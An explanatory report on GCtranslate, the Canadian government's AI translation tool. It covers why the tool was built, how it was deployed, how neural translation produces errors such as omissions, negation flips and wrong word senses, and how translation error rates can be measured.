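# Translation errors by GCtranslate, the Canadian government's AI translator

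## What is GCtranslate, and why did the government build it?

GCtranslate is an AI tool that Canadian federal employees use to translate texts between English and French. On 3 November 2026, the technology news site MobileSyrup reported many translation errors in the tool's first six months in *The government's AI translation tool keeps making mistakes* (2026). The Translation Bureau, the government's own translation service, developed GCtranslate and first released it within its parent department in June 2025. The government began extending the tool to the rest of the public service on 30 April 2026 and expects to finish in March 2027.

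### Translation in a bilingual government

The Official Languages Act gives English and French equal status in federal institutions, so departments must publish anything meant for the whole country, such as tax guides and food recalls, in both languages. Many internal documents must also be in both, because English-speaking and French-speaking employees work together. Most of this text is first written in English. According to the Translation Bureau's *Data and facts for fiscal year 2025–2026*, about 93% of the translations that its professionals did for departments that year were from English into French, and 7% were from French into English. Bad translation therefore mainly affects French speakers, as Antoine Hersberger, a vice-president of the translators' union CAPE, pointed out in Capital Current's *Federal push toward AI translation threatens French and jobs for public servants*.

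The Translation Bureau, founded in 1934, is part of Public Services and Procurement Canada (PSPC), the department that buys goods and manages buildings for the rest of the government. It serves Parliament, the federal courts, and departments and agencies. Its staff translate documents, interpret at debates and meetings, and maintain TERMIUM Plus, a public terminology bank. *Union calls out Carney government over cuts to translation bureau* (Morrison, 2026) reported that the Bureau had 1,172 employees in March 2026. Of these, 683 were counted as translators, including some managers who do not translate. The same article reported that the Bureau plans to lose 339 people through retirements and resignations over five years.

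Since 1995 the Bureau has operated much like a private company, according to Public Services and Procurement Canada's *The Translation Bureau* (2024). It bills for its services and gets most of its budget from those fees. Parliament has to use the Bureau, but a department can hire an outside firm, or its employees can translate text themselves with whatever software they have.

### Why the Bureau built its own tool

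In a December 2024 slide deck, the Bureau said it believed that many employees were pasting government text into free internet tools. The business news site The Logic obtained the deck through an access-to-information request. *Ottawa rushes to build its own AI translator* (Reevely and Hemmadi, 2025) reported that demand from departments and agencies fell by 17% in the fiscal year 2023–24, although all the Bureau's indicators showed that the government was producing more text. The Bureau concluded that the work was going to the free tools and to translators that some departments had built themselves.

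This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The Bureau seems to have inferred it from falling orders and rising output, rather than from any count of what employees typed into Google. Its managers have since given the same explanation. Zepporah Toh, a senior director for AI at PSPC, said in a late 2025 talk that employees had grown impatient because a translation could take a couple of days or a couple of weeks, while a website gave an answer at once (posted online later by the Canada School of Public Service as *The GCtranslate Prototype, by Public Services and Procurement Canada*, 2026). Jean-François Lymburner, the Bureau's chief executive, told the House of Commons committee on official languages on 7 October 2025 that staff had been going to Google for a translation here and there, as people do on vacation (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #3 for Official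 Languages in the 45th Parliament*).

As early as 2016, a witness told a parliamentary committee that one million federal users went to Google Translate and similar tools every week, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. The figure presumably counts visits, since the public service has only about 350,000 people. The Bureau responded with a self-service tool to help employees understand texts in their second language. The witness said it was not for producing official translations.

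The government was worried about where text entered into free translation tools went. Their servers are often outside Canada and may store whatever a user enters, according to the Translation Bureau's *Using artificial intelligence for translation purposes*. Some of what federal employees write is sensitive. The government labels information Protected B if its release could seriously injure a person, an organization or a government, and it restricts the systems on which employees may handle it. Neither Toh's talk nor the account in The Logic mentions a specific document leaking through a translation website, so the case for a secure tool rested on the risk of a leak and on how common the use of free tools had become.

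Justice Canada had meanwhile dealt with the problem on its own. In October 2023 it began using JUSTranslate, an AI translator that runs on Microsoft's Azure cloud and translates several languages into English or French. The department forbids staff to paste documents under solicitor-client privilege into public translation services, so it needed a tool approved for Protected B information. It also wanted to preserve layouts, because slide presentations and written court submissions should look much the same in both languages, and replacing the text slide by slide is slow. Human translators still handled official legal publications.

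Drawing on the same set of documents, Reevely and Hemmadi reported that JUSTranslate processed about 20,000 documents and more than 57 million words in its first year. That total, which includes tests and experiments, equals about 15% of the 371 million words that the entire Bureau translated in 2023–24. The Justice Department acknowledged that some of this work would otherwise have gone to the Bureau.

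The Bureau was concerned that if each department built its own tool, the government would pay repeatedly for the same thing and employees in different departments would use different software.

The Bureau also had a financial reason to worry. It is funded largely by what it bills, so fewer orders mean less income. Its translation revenue fell from $132.3 million in 2023–24 to $120.1 million in 2024–25, according to Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Translation Bureau Revolving Fund*. GCtranslate has not reversed the decline in orders. The Bureau's professionals translated about 325 million words in 2024–25, according to the Translation Bureau's *Data and facts for fiscal year 2024–2025*, and about 253 million in 2025–26. An election reduced the parliamentary work in the later year, but the number of words translated for departments also fell by a fifth, from 263 million to 210 million.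 The government says GCtranslate takes over routine texts so that translators can spend their time on difficult ones, and has never described it as a way to win back the lost work.

The resulting plan was a single tool for everybody. The government made it the first "lighthouse project" of its AI Strategy for the Federal Public Service 2025–2027, meaning one that other departments should learn from when building AI tools that can grow to serve the whole government.

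### From pilot to general use

The Bureau and its partners at PSPC released the first version, PSPC Translate, to the department's roughly 19,000 employees on 10 June 2025, only six months after the December 2024 deck. Toh said that senior executives had asked for a "minimal viable product", the smallest version that employees could use, which the team would then improve and extend. She estimated that going through the usual sequence of project approvals would have meant a release in two or three years, and the team did not have time for all of them. Some delays came from the computing side. According to the Government of Canada's *Delivering secure access for GCtranslate*, the software was almost ready before the cloud infrastructure was, and the pilot could not proceed without secure single sign-on, which lets employees log in with their ordinary work account.

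On 25 September 2025 the Bureau opened the tool, now named GCtranslate, to five more organizations. The Translation Bureau's *GCtranslate*, a slide deck for users, lists them: the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, the Privy Council Office (which supports the prime minister and cabinet), the Department of Finance, Canadian Heritage, and the Financial Transactions and Reports Analysis Centre of Canada, which combats money laundering. The minister responsible, Joël Lightbound, announced the launch four days later in a news release, the Government of Canada's *GCtranslate* (2025). The Treasury Board Secretariat, the central agency that sets technology and official-languages policy, later joined the pilot as its seventh organization.

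The general roll-out began on 30 April 2026. It is proceeding one organization at a time and should end in March 2027, according to the Government of Canada's *GCtranslate deployed government-wide to support official languages in the federal public service* (2026). Parks Canada, for example, got the tool in May. By 30 June 2026, employees of 69 federal organizations could use it. Lymburner had put the total at about 100 departments and agencies.

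In May 2026, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Policy Implementation Notice for Departmental Adoption of GCtranslate* directed institutions to make GCtranslate their default AI tool for routine internal translation as soon as it becomes available to them. Institutions that cannot comply immediately, for example because of an existing contract, have 90 days to say so. The policy is the government's remedy for the duplication that JUSTranslate had come to represent, but any systematic weakness in GCtranslate will now affect every institution that adopts it.

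Officials have published running totals of the words translated since the launch of 10 June 2025:

| Date | Words translated since launch | Source |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | More than 60 million, in three months | Government of Canada |
| 7 October 2025 | More than 70 million | openparliament.ca |
| Late 2025 | 142 million | Canada School of Public Service |
| 18 June 2026 | More than 300 million | Government of Canada |
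| 30 June 2026 | About 380 million | Translation Bureau |

The last two figures are only twelve days apart, so the 300 million was probably a cautious round number, or already out of date when the minister's office used it.

In the early months inside PSPC, by the Bureau's count, about 800 people used the tool on an average day and translated about a million words with it, or some 1,250 words each. Toh said that in three months the tool had handled four times the usual annual volume. She must have meant the volume that PSPC itself orders from the Bureau, since the Bureau as a whole translates hundreds of millions of words a year. She said employees were using the tool for everyday texts they had never sent to the Bureau. If she is right, GCtranslate took over some work from translators, but it also translated many texts that would otherwise have gone untranslated or been put through free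 websites.

GCtranslate translated about 380 million words in under thirteen months, while the Bureau's translators produced 253 million in the fiscal year 2025–26. The totals aren't directly comparable, because much of GCtranslate's work is emails and meeting notes, while much of the translators' is Cabinet documents and parliamentary papers.

GCtranslate also does a larger share of its work from French into English, about 30% of its output compared with 7% for the professionals. Michèle LaRose, a PSPC spokesperson, told Capital Current that there was a "noticeable increase" in French-to-English translation after the tool arrived. The higher share could come from French-speaking employees writing in French more often and using the tool to produce the English, which would be encouraging, or from English speakers using it to read French documents. The published numbers do not separate the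 two.

### What a user does

Employees open GCtranslate from its page on GCXchange, the government's internal website, while connected to the work network. They log in with their usual network username and password. At Parks Canada, users also pick their organization from a list the first time they log in (El-Komos, 2026, *Discover GCtranslate*).

The employee then pastes text into a box, which holds up to 50,000 characters (very roughly 8,000 English words), or uploads a document. The tool takes one document at a time, up to 10 MB, and the Bureau advises splitting larger files or removing their images. It accepts Word, PowerPoint and Excel files, saved emails, web pages, and several plain-text and translation-exchange formats, but the list in the Bureau's user deck doesn't include PDF. There is no daily limit. The translation comes back immediately, and the Bureau tells users to review it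 carefully.

Users can ask a translator at the Bureau for help through a function named "Ask a translator". The translator will give an opinion or language advice, or revise the translation by checking it against the original and correcting it. El-Komos told Parks Canada staff that they would typically get an answer within one business day. The request is a separate step, and the tool delivers its translation whether or not the user makes one.

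### What the government says in its favour

The government's first argument for GCtranslate over a free website is security. It says the tool is safe for information up to and including Protected B and that the data stay in Canada. Toh reminded her audience that the tool may not be used for Secret documents. JUSTranslate, which Justice Canada built for itself, was already approved for Protected B, so in this respect GCtranslate is an improvement on Google Translate but not on JUSTranslate. The government's argument for GCtranslate over departments' own tools is that a shared system saves each department the cost of buying or developing one.

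The Bureau also says that, because it trained GCtranslate on Canadian translations, the tool uses the government's own terminology and takes account of Canada's "cultural and linguistic realities". Canadian usage does differ in practice. Reevely and Hemmadi found that a web search for the French of "single file" tends to return *en file indienne* (literally "in Indian file"), a Parisian idiom that a Canadian public servant would avoid.

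The official evidence on GCtranslate's accuracy is weaker than the evidence on its security and storage. Lymburner told the committee that the Bureau's language professionals had found its quality better than that of other tools, but he gave no figures. The Bureau also cites a user satisfaction rate above 90% from the months when the tool was in use inside PSPC. User satisfaction is a weak guide to accuracy here, because people who need a machine to write French often can't judge the French it produces.

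## What was reported in November 2026?

In a one-sentence summary of its article of 3 November 2026, MobileSyrup wrote that GCtranslate had "a ton of translating errors in its first six months of existence". The summary gives no number, examples or department names. The phrase "has been revealed" suggests that somebody else found the errors and MobileSyrup was passing on the news. The source could have been an internal document, user complaints, an answer to a question in Parliament or a test of the tool. Searches in English and French found neither the original record nor a second news report about it. The record may well exist, but without it there is no way to tell how many errors it listed or whether the list was complete.

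It is also unclear which six months MobileSyrup meant. Taken literally, the first six months of the tool's existence ran from its launch in June 2025 to December 2025. But the article appeared six months and four days after the general roll-out began on 30 April 2026, so MobileSyrup may have been counting from then. The literal reading is somewhat more likely, because the tool had existed for more than ten months before the roll-out, and a record from the pilot could easily have taken until November 2026 to become public. In that case, the errors came from a prototype that only a few organizations were using, rather than from the version that the government was telling all its institutions to adopt.

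The searches turned up no example of an error from the disclosure. The closest thing is a slide headed "Examples of errors" in the Government of Canada user deck from the pilot. It shows a single pair of words, the English "bin" and the French "poubelle" (garbage can), which would be the wrong translation for a storage bin, for instance. The slide gives no sentence for context and does not attribute the translation to GCtranslate, so it may just illustrate how translation software can choose the wrong meaning of a word.

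Searches found no government response to the November report and no announcement of a correction to the tool. The Translation Bureau was already warning users by May 2026 that all AI tools can make mistakes, so that warning was not a response to the report.

It is unknown whether any of the errors reached the public or harmed anyone. The Government of Canada deck recommends AI translation for text such as informal emails, Teams messages and minutes of internal meetings, and warns that errors in documents meant for the public could have serious consequences. If employees followed this advice, most of the errors probably stayed inside the government, though they could still have misled colleagues.

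According to Vachon (2026), in *Fédéral*, an article for the French-language Ontario news outlet ONFR, the translators' union CAPE complained in December 2026 that federal translation increasingly goes through AI without anyone reviewing it. Its vice-president Antoine Hersberger said that the availability of "the AI tool" had become an excuse for lower quality, because clients often expect hundreds of thousands of words within a few days. CAPE has an interest in the matter, since AI is taking over some of its members' work, but those members are also well placed to see what clients ask for. The complaint was about AI translation in Parliament and the government generally, and it doesn't show that any particular GCtranslate error was released.

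## How does the tool translate, and where do errors come from?

MobileSyrup gave no examples of GCtranslate's errors, but the way translation software works makes some mistakes much more likely than others. Although the government has not published the tool's full design, nearly all current translation systems follow the same basic steps, and officials have described some of these steps for GCtranslate.

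### Preparing the training data

The Bureau trained GCtranslate on its own archive, a bilingual corpus (texts paired with their translations) of 8 billion words, according to the Government of Canada. Mallette (2022), the Bureau's director of innovation, reported its output in 2021–22 as 360 million words in the presentation *Hand in 01101000 01100001 01101110 01100100 with the Machine* (the digits spell "hand"). At that rate, 8 billion words is about 22 years of work, or 11 if the count includes both languages.

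The archive holds much more than Hansard, the public record of parliamentary debates, which developers have used for decades to train translation software. Lymburner told the official languages committee that the Bureau also has data by subject field, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. The Government of Canada user deck describes all the training data as Canadian content translated by the Bureau's translators. That may not be quite accurate, because the Bureau was sending about 45% of its business to outside suppliers in 2022, by Mallette's figures, and their translations are presumably in the archive too.

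Old translations need preparation before an AI can be trained on them. Around 2010 the Bureau still kept its texts in some 600 separate databases, which it then merged into one "megacorpus". Software has to match each sentence with its translation, and somebody has to remove bad matches, duplicates and outdated terms. Mallette also recommended deleting single-word segments, because they can mislead the AI. For example, "File" alone on a form could be a noun or a verb, and could refer to a paper folder or a computer file, so the right French word on one form may be wrong on another. For one trial, with 10 million words from the Immigration and Refugee Board, the Bureau anonymized the texts before training on them. This is a sensible precaution, since a model can sometimes reproduce passages from its training data.

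In her talk, published by the Canada School of Public Service, Toh said that curating and cleaning the corpus took a lot of time. The team was still doing this work for the government-wide release in late 2025, so the pilot version went to users before it was finished.

### From source text to translation

A translation model is a neural network, in effect a very large formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. In training, the software runs an English sentence through the network and calculates the probability the network gives to each successive word of the human translator's French. It then adjusts the numbers to make those words more probable, and repeats this across the corpus. The usual penalty for each word is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the translator's choice. A probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1, and 0.28 gives about 1.3. The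 penalty does not depend on how much the word matters to the reader.

When an employee submits a text, the software first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word is usually one token, while a rare name or acronym may become several. For example, "FINTRAC", Canada's anti-money-laundering agency, might become "FIN", "TR" and "AC". The software turns each token into a list of numbers, then encodes the source text by recalculating each token's numbers using the tokens around it. This gives "bin" different numbers in "recycling bin" than in "bin at airport security", so the software can distinguish the two meanings.

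The software then produces the translation one token at a time, using this rule:

p(y|x) = ∏ p(y_t | y_1…y_(t−1), x)

Here x is the source text, y is a complete translation, y_t is the token at position t in the translation, and y_1…y_(t−1) are the tokens before it. The vertical bar means "given", and ∏ means the product over all positions, from the first token to a marker that ends the text. So the probability of a whole translation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and each token's probability depends on the source text and the French produced so far.

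Suppose the English is "Place these items in a bin" and the software has already produced *Placez ces objets dans* ("Place these items in"). With invented probabilities, and treating each word as one token, the next two steps might look like this:

| Continuation | Probability of the article | Probability of the noun after it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| *une poubelle* (a garbage can) | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
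| *un bac* (a tray or tub) | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| *un contenant* (a container) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| *une corbeille* (a basket) | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.055 |

The software picks *une poubelle*, the most probable continuation, which is wrong if the sign is at a security checkpoint. The figure of 0.44 reflects which words tended to follow in similar training sentences, not the chance that the translation is correct. If most of the bins in those sentences were for garbage, *une poubelle* gets the highest probability. Choosing the feminine *une* also makes *bac* and *contenant* unlikely before the noun appears, because both are masculine. Many systems reduce this problem by keeping several partial translations and comparing them a few words later, but here they would still choose *une poubelle*.

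More context can fix the mistake. If the software also processed the heading "Security screening", the probability of *un* might rise to 0.85 and that of *bac* after it to 0.80, giving *un bac* a probability of 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68.

If the employee uploaded a file rather than pasting text, the software then has to put the French back where the English was, with the same headings, links, bold type and table cells.

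### Retraining

In most systems of this kind, the network's numbers stay fixed between training runs. If an employee corrects a mistake in a document, the next person to submit the same sentence will probably get the same mistake. The Government of Canada says it will retrain the model periodically on "professionally curated data" to improve it and keep its vocabulary current. It has not said how often, or whether the data will include users' corrections. Jullian Paquin, a PSPC spokesperson, said the Bureau's translators help refine the tool and update its lexicon, according to The Hill Times' *From chatbots to translation*.

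Retraining helps only if the new translations are good. The Bureau's translators have worked with neural machine translation since 2017, so part of the recent archive is probably machine drafts that people corrected. Mallette warned in 2022 that if the Bureau told its staff to make these drafts merely "good enough", the results would go into the training data and the quality of machine translation would decline. She wanted translators to correct more than each job required. Hersberger, the union vice-president, told Reevely and Hemmadi in 2025 that translators were instead under pressure to work faster and at lower quality. If he is right, the curators will have to keep much of the recent work out of the training data.

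### Which model does GCtranslate use?

The Bureau has translated weather alerts automatically since about 1977. A slide in Toh's talk dates its later steps. In 2016, the Bureau gave public servants a comprehension tool that used statistical machine translation, an older technique that picks translations by counting how often phrases match in paired texts. The Bureau's own translators got neural machine translation in 2017, trained versions in 2020 and a trained legal version in 2022. For 2025, the slide lists "analysis and testing" of large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT.

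The two newer technologies differ mainly in their training data. A dedicated neural translation model learns from sentences paired with their translations, and normally has one part that encodes the source and another that produces the translation. A large language model first learns to predict the next token in enormous amounts of ordinary text, most of it not translated. When it translates, it usually processes the instruction, the source and the translation so far as one sequence. The formula applies to both, but for a language model x also includes the instruction to translate.

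The slide doesn't show which of them GCtranslate uses. Toh spoke of the Bureau's progress "from neural machine translation to generative AI, which is being used today", but she could have meant the tool or the Bureau's work in general. The model's name and supplier don't appear in her talk, the two news releases, the user deck or the Translation Bureau's guidance on AI. The federal register of AI systems may help, since it records whether each system "was built in house or by a vendor", according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025).

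Lightbound, the minister, called GCtranslate "developed in-house", which could still mean that the Bureau customized a company's model. In earlier trials described by Mallette, the Bureau trained custom models with what she listed as "MS Collab custom NMT", apparently a Microsoft product, and used a translation hub from the company Intento. Reevely and Hemmadi reported that the Bureau's translators use commercial software from DeepL and TradooIT. The National Research Council supplies AI tools for parliamentary translators, but Lymburner mentioned those separately from GCtranslate in his opening statement on openparliament.ca. Any of these could have contributed to GCtranslate, but there is no public evidence that any did.

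The best clue is El-Komos's statement, in the notice to Parks Canada staff, that the tool "is trained exclusively on Translation Bureau content". Taken literally, this suggests a dedicated translation model. Eight billion words is plenty to train one, but developers of large language models typically use trillions. El-Komos may, however, have been describing only the last stage, in which the Bureau trained an existing model further on its own texts. The difference affects which errors are likely. A model first trained on the open internet retains patterns from that text, such as European French usage, while a model trained only on the archive has had little exposure to anything except official prose.

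### The "bin" and "single file" examples

The Bureau's own examples of bad translation both involve a word with more than one meaning. The user deck pairs "bin" with *poubelle* (garbage can), as does the French version, the Translation Bureau's *GCtraduction*. The pair matches a picture in the December 2024 deck that Reevely and Hemmadi described, which shows a sign, apparently at a security checkpoint, about keys, coins, pocket knives and smartphones. In English the sign tells people to put these things "in a bin", but in French it says to put them in the garbage (*Placez ces objets dans une poubelle*).

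The list of objects should have helped the software choose the right noun, because people don't normally throw away keys and a smartphone together. But the list had no effect if whoever made the sign pasted in only the last sentence, or if the software translated each line separately.

The other picture shows a road sign that tells cyclists to ride single file. The French reads *un seul fichier*, which means "one file" in the sense of a computer file or dossier. It should be *à la file*, one behind another. "Single file" is a set phrase here that describes how to ride. A system that treats it as an ordinary adjective and noun gets *seul* and *fichier*, which are common translations of the two words. Government training data could make this mistake more likely, because public servants write about putting documents into a single file much more often than they write about cyclists.

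Neither example is known to come from GCtranslate. The December 2024 deck predates the tool, and the article does not identify the software behind either sign. A person using a bilingual dictionary could have made both mistakes. They are still useful examples because short texts with little context, such as signs, headings, buttons and table cells, are hard for any translation system.

### Official terms and Canadian usage

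Federal organizations, programs and job titles have official names in both languages, and even a sensible translation is an error if it isn't the official name. Acronyms are harder to translate because the letters alone don't indicate the French equivalent. PSPC is SPAC in French. "DM" in an internal message could mean a deputy minister, which is SM (*sous-ministre*) in French, or a direct message. A program that the government announced last week isn't in the training data, so software will tend to translate its name literally or leave the acronym in English.

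The Bureau's terminology database, TERMIUM Plus, holds over 4 million terms in four languages, according to Bohbot's *The Canadian Translation Bureau*. The published descriptions don't make clear whether GCtranslate looks up terms there as it translates or only learned official vocabulary from the corpus.

A model trained on French from all countries sometimes uses European terms, because France produces far more text than French-speaking Canada. Often these terms only sound foreign to Canadians, like *week-end* for *fin de semaine*, but some are misleading. *Déjeuner* means lunch in France but breakfast in Quebec, where lunch is *dîner*, so readers in Quebec could mistake an invitation to a working lunch for one to breakfast.

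### Omissions and inventions

The formula does not require the software to translate every part of the source. At each step, one of the options is the marker that ends the text, and if it becomes the most probable option too early, the translation omits the rest of the sentence. The software can also skip one of two similar clauses, because the French already produced resembles a translation of both. The training data contribute to these omissions because good translators merge sentences and cut repetition, so the corpus contains many pairs in which the French is legitimately shorter than the English.

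Hersberger told Reevely and Hemmadi that clients who switch to AI tools usually return to human translators within months, after finding "massive mistakes or omissions". He speaks for the translators, and the continuing fall in the Bureau's orders suggests that most clients have not returned. But a client who reads only the French may never notice an omission, because the remaining text is fluent.

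The model can also add content that isn't in the source, often called hallucination, for a related reason. It chooses each new token based partly on the source and partly on the French it has already produced. If the source is a fragment, a garbled line or an unfamiliar acronym, the model relies largely on the French. For instance, thousands of government letters end by inviting the reader to get in touch, so a model might add that closing to a letter that has none. Misaligned pairs in the corpus, where the French includes a sentence missing from the English, make additions more likely.

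### Numbers and negation

A number can change in translation because software splits long figures into several tokens and generates each separately. Errors can also come from the word "billion", which means "trillion" in French. A system that copies the word instead of translating it as *milliard* turns a $2-billion program into a $2-trillion one.

Negation often depends on one or two short words. "Employees may not share this file" could mean that they are forbidden to share it or that they might not share it, and French needs different wording for each. "Must not" and "need not" look alike in English, but the first forbids something and the second makes it optional. Training may penalize a missing *pas* ("not") no more than an unusual synonym, although the missing word reverses an instruction. Desmond Fisher, a translator and reviser at the Bureau, wrote in the Our Languages blog's *Translation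 and technology* (2025) that the newer tools still produce mistranslations that can "invert the author's line of argument". He also said their output is far better than that of the statistical systems, and that revising a machine's draft is now often quicker than translating from scratch.

### Lost context and damaged formatting

In "The committee reviewed the policy. It was out of date," the word "it" refers to the policy. In French the policy is feminine and the committee masculine, so the software has to choose between *elle* and *il*. If it chooses *il*, the French means that the committee was out of date. A system that translates one sentence at a time has to guess, because the noun is in the previous sentence. A system that processes the whole page has that information but may still choose the wrong pronoun. Fisher reported pronoun errors that misgender people, as well as terms that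 change from one sentence to the next. Terms change when two French translations are almost equally probable and a small difference in the surrounding words determines which one the software uses. Readers of a contract or a set of instructions may then think that the two terms refer to different things.

The Bureau has not explained whether GCtranslate processes a long text as a whole or cuts it into sentences or sections first.

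Translation can disrupt a document's formatting, and formatting can also cause translation errors. French usually takes more room than English, so a translation into French may overflow a text box on a slide. If three words in an English sentence are bold, the software has to work out which French words to bold, and those may not be next to each other. If someone pressed Enter in the middle of a sentence to make it fit, the software may translate the two parts separately. Even a correct translation can damage a data file. GCtranslate accepts CSV files, in which commas separate the columns, so changing 1.5 to the French form, 1,5, can split the number across two columns.

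### Does the Bureau's own data make the tool more accurate?

Training on the Bureau's texts very likely helps with vocabulary, because a model learns the words in its training texts, and the Bureau's texts use official names and Canadian French. Mallette found that generic systems were of limited use in specialized fields. More recently, Ann Marie Boulanger, who teaches legal translation at McGill University, wrote in *Machine translation and AI in legal translation* (2026), on the Our Languages blog, that tools trained on texts from the right field can help keep terms consistent. These are the judgments of experienced practitioners rather than results of controlled experiments, but they fit what we would expect from the training process.

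The data help much less with errors that come from missing information. Past translations can't show whether the "bin" on a particular sign is for phones or for garbage. Boulanger also found that machine translation handles Canada's two legal systems poorly, the civil law of Quebec and the common law of the other provinces. Federal statutes call land and buildings *biens réels* where common law applies and *immeubles* where civil law does. Both terms appear throughout the Bureau's archive, but the right one depends on where the property is, which the sentence may not mention. Fisher said more broadly that the more technical a text is, the less likely a machine is to produce a usable translation.

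The archive also consists mostly of formal texts, because those are what departments paid to have translated, while much of GCtranslate's work is informal messages. The archive probably has very little chatty, abbreviated, badly punctuated text, so a dedicated model trained only on the archive would have more trouble with such messages than a general language model that has processed billions of them. Mistakes usually matter least in these messages.

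The tool may also be weaker from French into English than from English into French, though nobody has published a comparison. The Bureau's professionals work mostly from English, so most of the French in the archive is probably translated. Translated French tends to follow English phrasing, which makes it different from the French that employees write themselves and enter into the tool.

Capital Current reported that Raymond Théberge, then Commissioner of Official Languages, warned about AI translation in general, saying the tools often rely on English data and can "miss cultural nuances". A corpus of paired texts reduces that problem because it contains roughly as much French as English. Some of the problem remains if the French was mostly translated from English, or if the Bureau started from a general model.

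Lymburner said the Bureau's language professionals judged GCtranslate better than other tools. This is believable for government texts in 2025, but he did not say which tools they compared or what texts they used. The choice of texts matters a great deal, and Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, called on researchers to stop evaluating translation systems on easy test sets. A general model of late 2026 is also much stronger than one of mid-2025, and a user can ask it for Canadian French and give it a list of official terms. GCtranslate's lead, if it had one, may have shrunk or disappeared unless the Bureau has improved the tool just as quickly.

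## How can its error rate be measured?

An error rate is the number of errors divided by the amount of text checked, usually given per 1,000 words. MobileSyrup gave neither number for GCtranslate. Even a complete list of the errors that employees reported would not give a rate, because people miss some errors and don't report all the ones they notice.

### Why a count of reports is not an error rate

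The number of reports that the Bureau receives is roughly:

reports = words translated × errors per word × share of errors reported

For GCtranslate, only the number of words is public. As an illustration, suppose the tool makes one serious error per 10,000 words. Then 300 million words contain 30,000 serious errors, and if the Bureau has 300 reports, users have reported 1% of them. But 300 reports would also fit a far better tool whose users report everything, or a far worse one whose users report almost nothing:

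| Serious errors per 10,000 words | Errors in 300 million words | Share reported, if there are 300 reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 300 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 3,000 | 10% |
| 1 | 30,000 | 1% |
| 10 | 300,000 | 0.1% |

A tool in the top row would be extraordinarily good. One in the bottom row would make a serious error about every three pages.

Users probably report only a small share of errors, and that share varies with the type of error. Anyone who reads French will notice a sign telling people to put their phones in the garbage, but few will notice that a memo is missing a sentence. A count of reports can also overstate the number of errors, since several people may report the same mistake and some complaints are about taste. The number of organizations with access rose from seven during the pilot to 69 by the end of June 2026, so reports would probably have increased even if the tool had improved.

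The Translation Bureau reports 85 incidents that interrupted interpretation in Parliament in 2022, 44 in 2023, 43 in 2024 and 15 in 2025. It adopted a new tracking system in 2024 and warns that the figures from before and after may not be comparable. The same page lists over 18,800 hours of interpretation for Parliament in 2025–26, which gives a rough rate of about 0.8 incidents per 1,000 hours. For GCtranslate, the page gives the number of words but no count of errors.

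### Scoring a translation by hand

To measure errors properly, someone who knows both languages has to compare a translation with its source. Researchers and translation companies often do this with Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scoring system in which annotators mark each wrong word or phrase and record the type of error and its severity. Each severity has a weight. A common choice is 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. The score is:

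penalty per 1,000 words = 1,000 × (sum of the weights) ÷ (number of source words)

Take this invented notice, which is 40 words long:

> The elevators will be closed from May 4 to May 8. Employees must not use the north stairs during the repairs. All visitors must sign in at the front desk. The deputy minister will hold a working lunch on Thursday.

Suppose that the software produces this French:

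> Les ascenseurs seront fermés du 4 mai au 8 mai. Les employés n'ont pas à utiliser l'escalier nord pendant les travaux. Le vice-ministre organisera un déjeuner de travail jeudi.

An annotator might mark five errors:

| French text | Problem | Type | Severity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *du 4 mai au 8 mai* | Repeats the month; *du 4 au 8 mai* is more natural | Style | Minor | 1 |
| *n'ont pas à utiliser* | Means "do not have to use", so the ban is gone | Mistranslation | Critical | 25 |
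| (nothing) | The sentence about visitors is missing | Omission | Major | 5 |
| *vice-ministre* | The federal title is *sous-ministre* | Terminology | Minor | 1 |
| *déjeuner de travail* | Readers in Quebec may expect breakfast | Regional usage | Major | 5 |

The weights add up to 37, so the penalty is 1,000 × 37 ÷ 40 = 925 points per 1,000 words. The unweighted error rate is 1,000 × 5 ÷ 40 = 125 errors per 1,000 words. Both are very high because the example has five errors in four sentences. If the notice were part of an otherwise error-free document of 2,000 words, the penalty would be 18.5 points per 1,000 words.

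The result depends heavily on the annotator's judgment of severity. Someone who thought the stairs were inconvenient but not dangerous might call the second error major instead of critical, which would cut the penalty from 925 to 425.

The total can also be misleading. Of two 2,000-word documents, one with 25 small flaws of style and one with a single reversed safety instruction, both score 12.5 points per 1,000 words, but only the second could get somebody hurt. A government that cares about harm should therefore count critical errors separately. Specia's *Critical error categories and examples* gives guidelines for professional translators who were identifying such errors. The translators sorted the errors into categories, such as hate or profanity that differs between the source and the translation, but ultimately they only had to decide whether a sentence contained any critical error.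 These yes-or-no answers are easy to turn into a rate.

Reviewers often disagree about how good a translation is. In *Hy-MT3* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Tencent, ten professional annotators scored the same 651 translations between Chinese and English from 0 to 100. The ten scores for a translation had a standard deviation of about 16 points on average. Given two translations of the same text, the average annotator's choice of the better one matched the experts' corrected scores only 54.7% of the time. Some pairs were presumably close in quality, and overall scores leave more room for opinion than a list of marked errors. Still, an error rate for GCtranslate based on one reviewer per text would be hard to trust.

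### What automatic metrics measure

Human scoring is slow, so developers mostly use software to score translations. The oldest metrics count the words or letters that a translation shares with a reference, which is a translation of the same text that a person has written or approved. Suppose the reference for the second sentence of the notice is *Les employés ne doivent pas utiliser l'escalier nord pendant les travaux*. A translation that drops *ne* and *pas* means that employees must use the stairs, yet it contains 9 of the reference's 11 words. *Il est interdit au personnel d'emprunter l'escalier nord durant les réparations* is a correct translation but shares only 3 words with the reference.

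Later metrics use neural networks trained on human scores, so they can give credit for a good paraphrase. The newest approach is to give the source and the translation to a large language model and ask it to find the errors. WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, tests all these methods. WMT (2026) ranks them by how closely their scores follow those of human annotators. *Hy-MT3* reproduces the results for eight translation directions, including these:

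| Metric | How it works | Agreement on single passages | Agreement on whole systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | Counts letter sequences shared with a reference | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| COMET22 | Neural network, with a reference | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| COMETKiwi22 | Neural network, without a reference | 0.426 | 0.724 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Large language model, without a reference | 0.736 | 0.924 |

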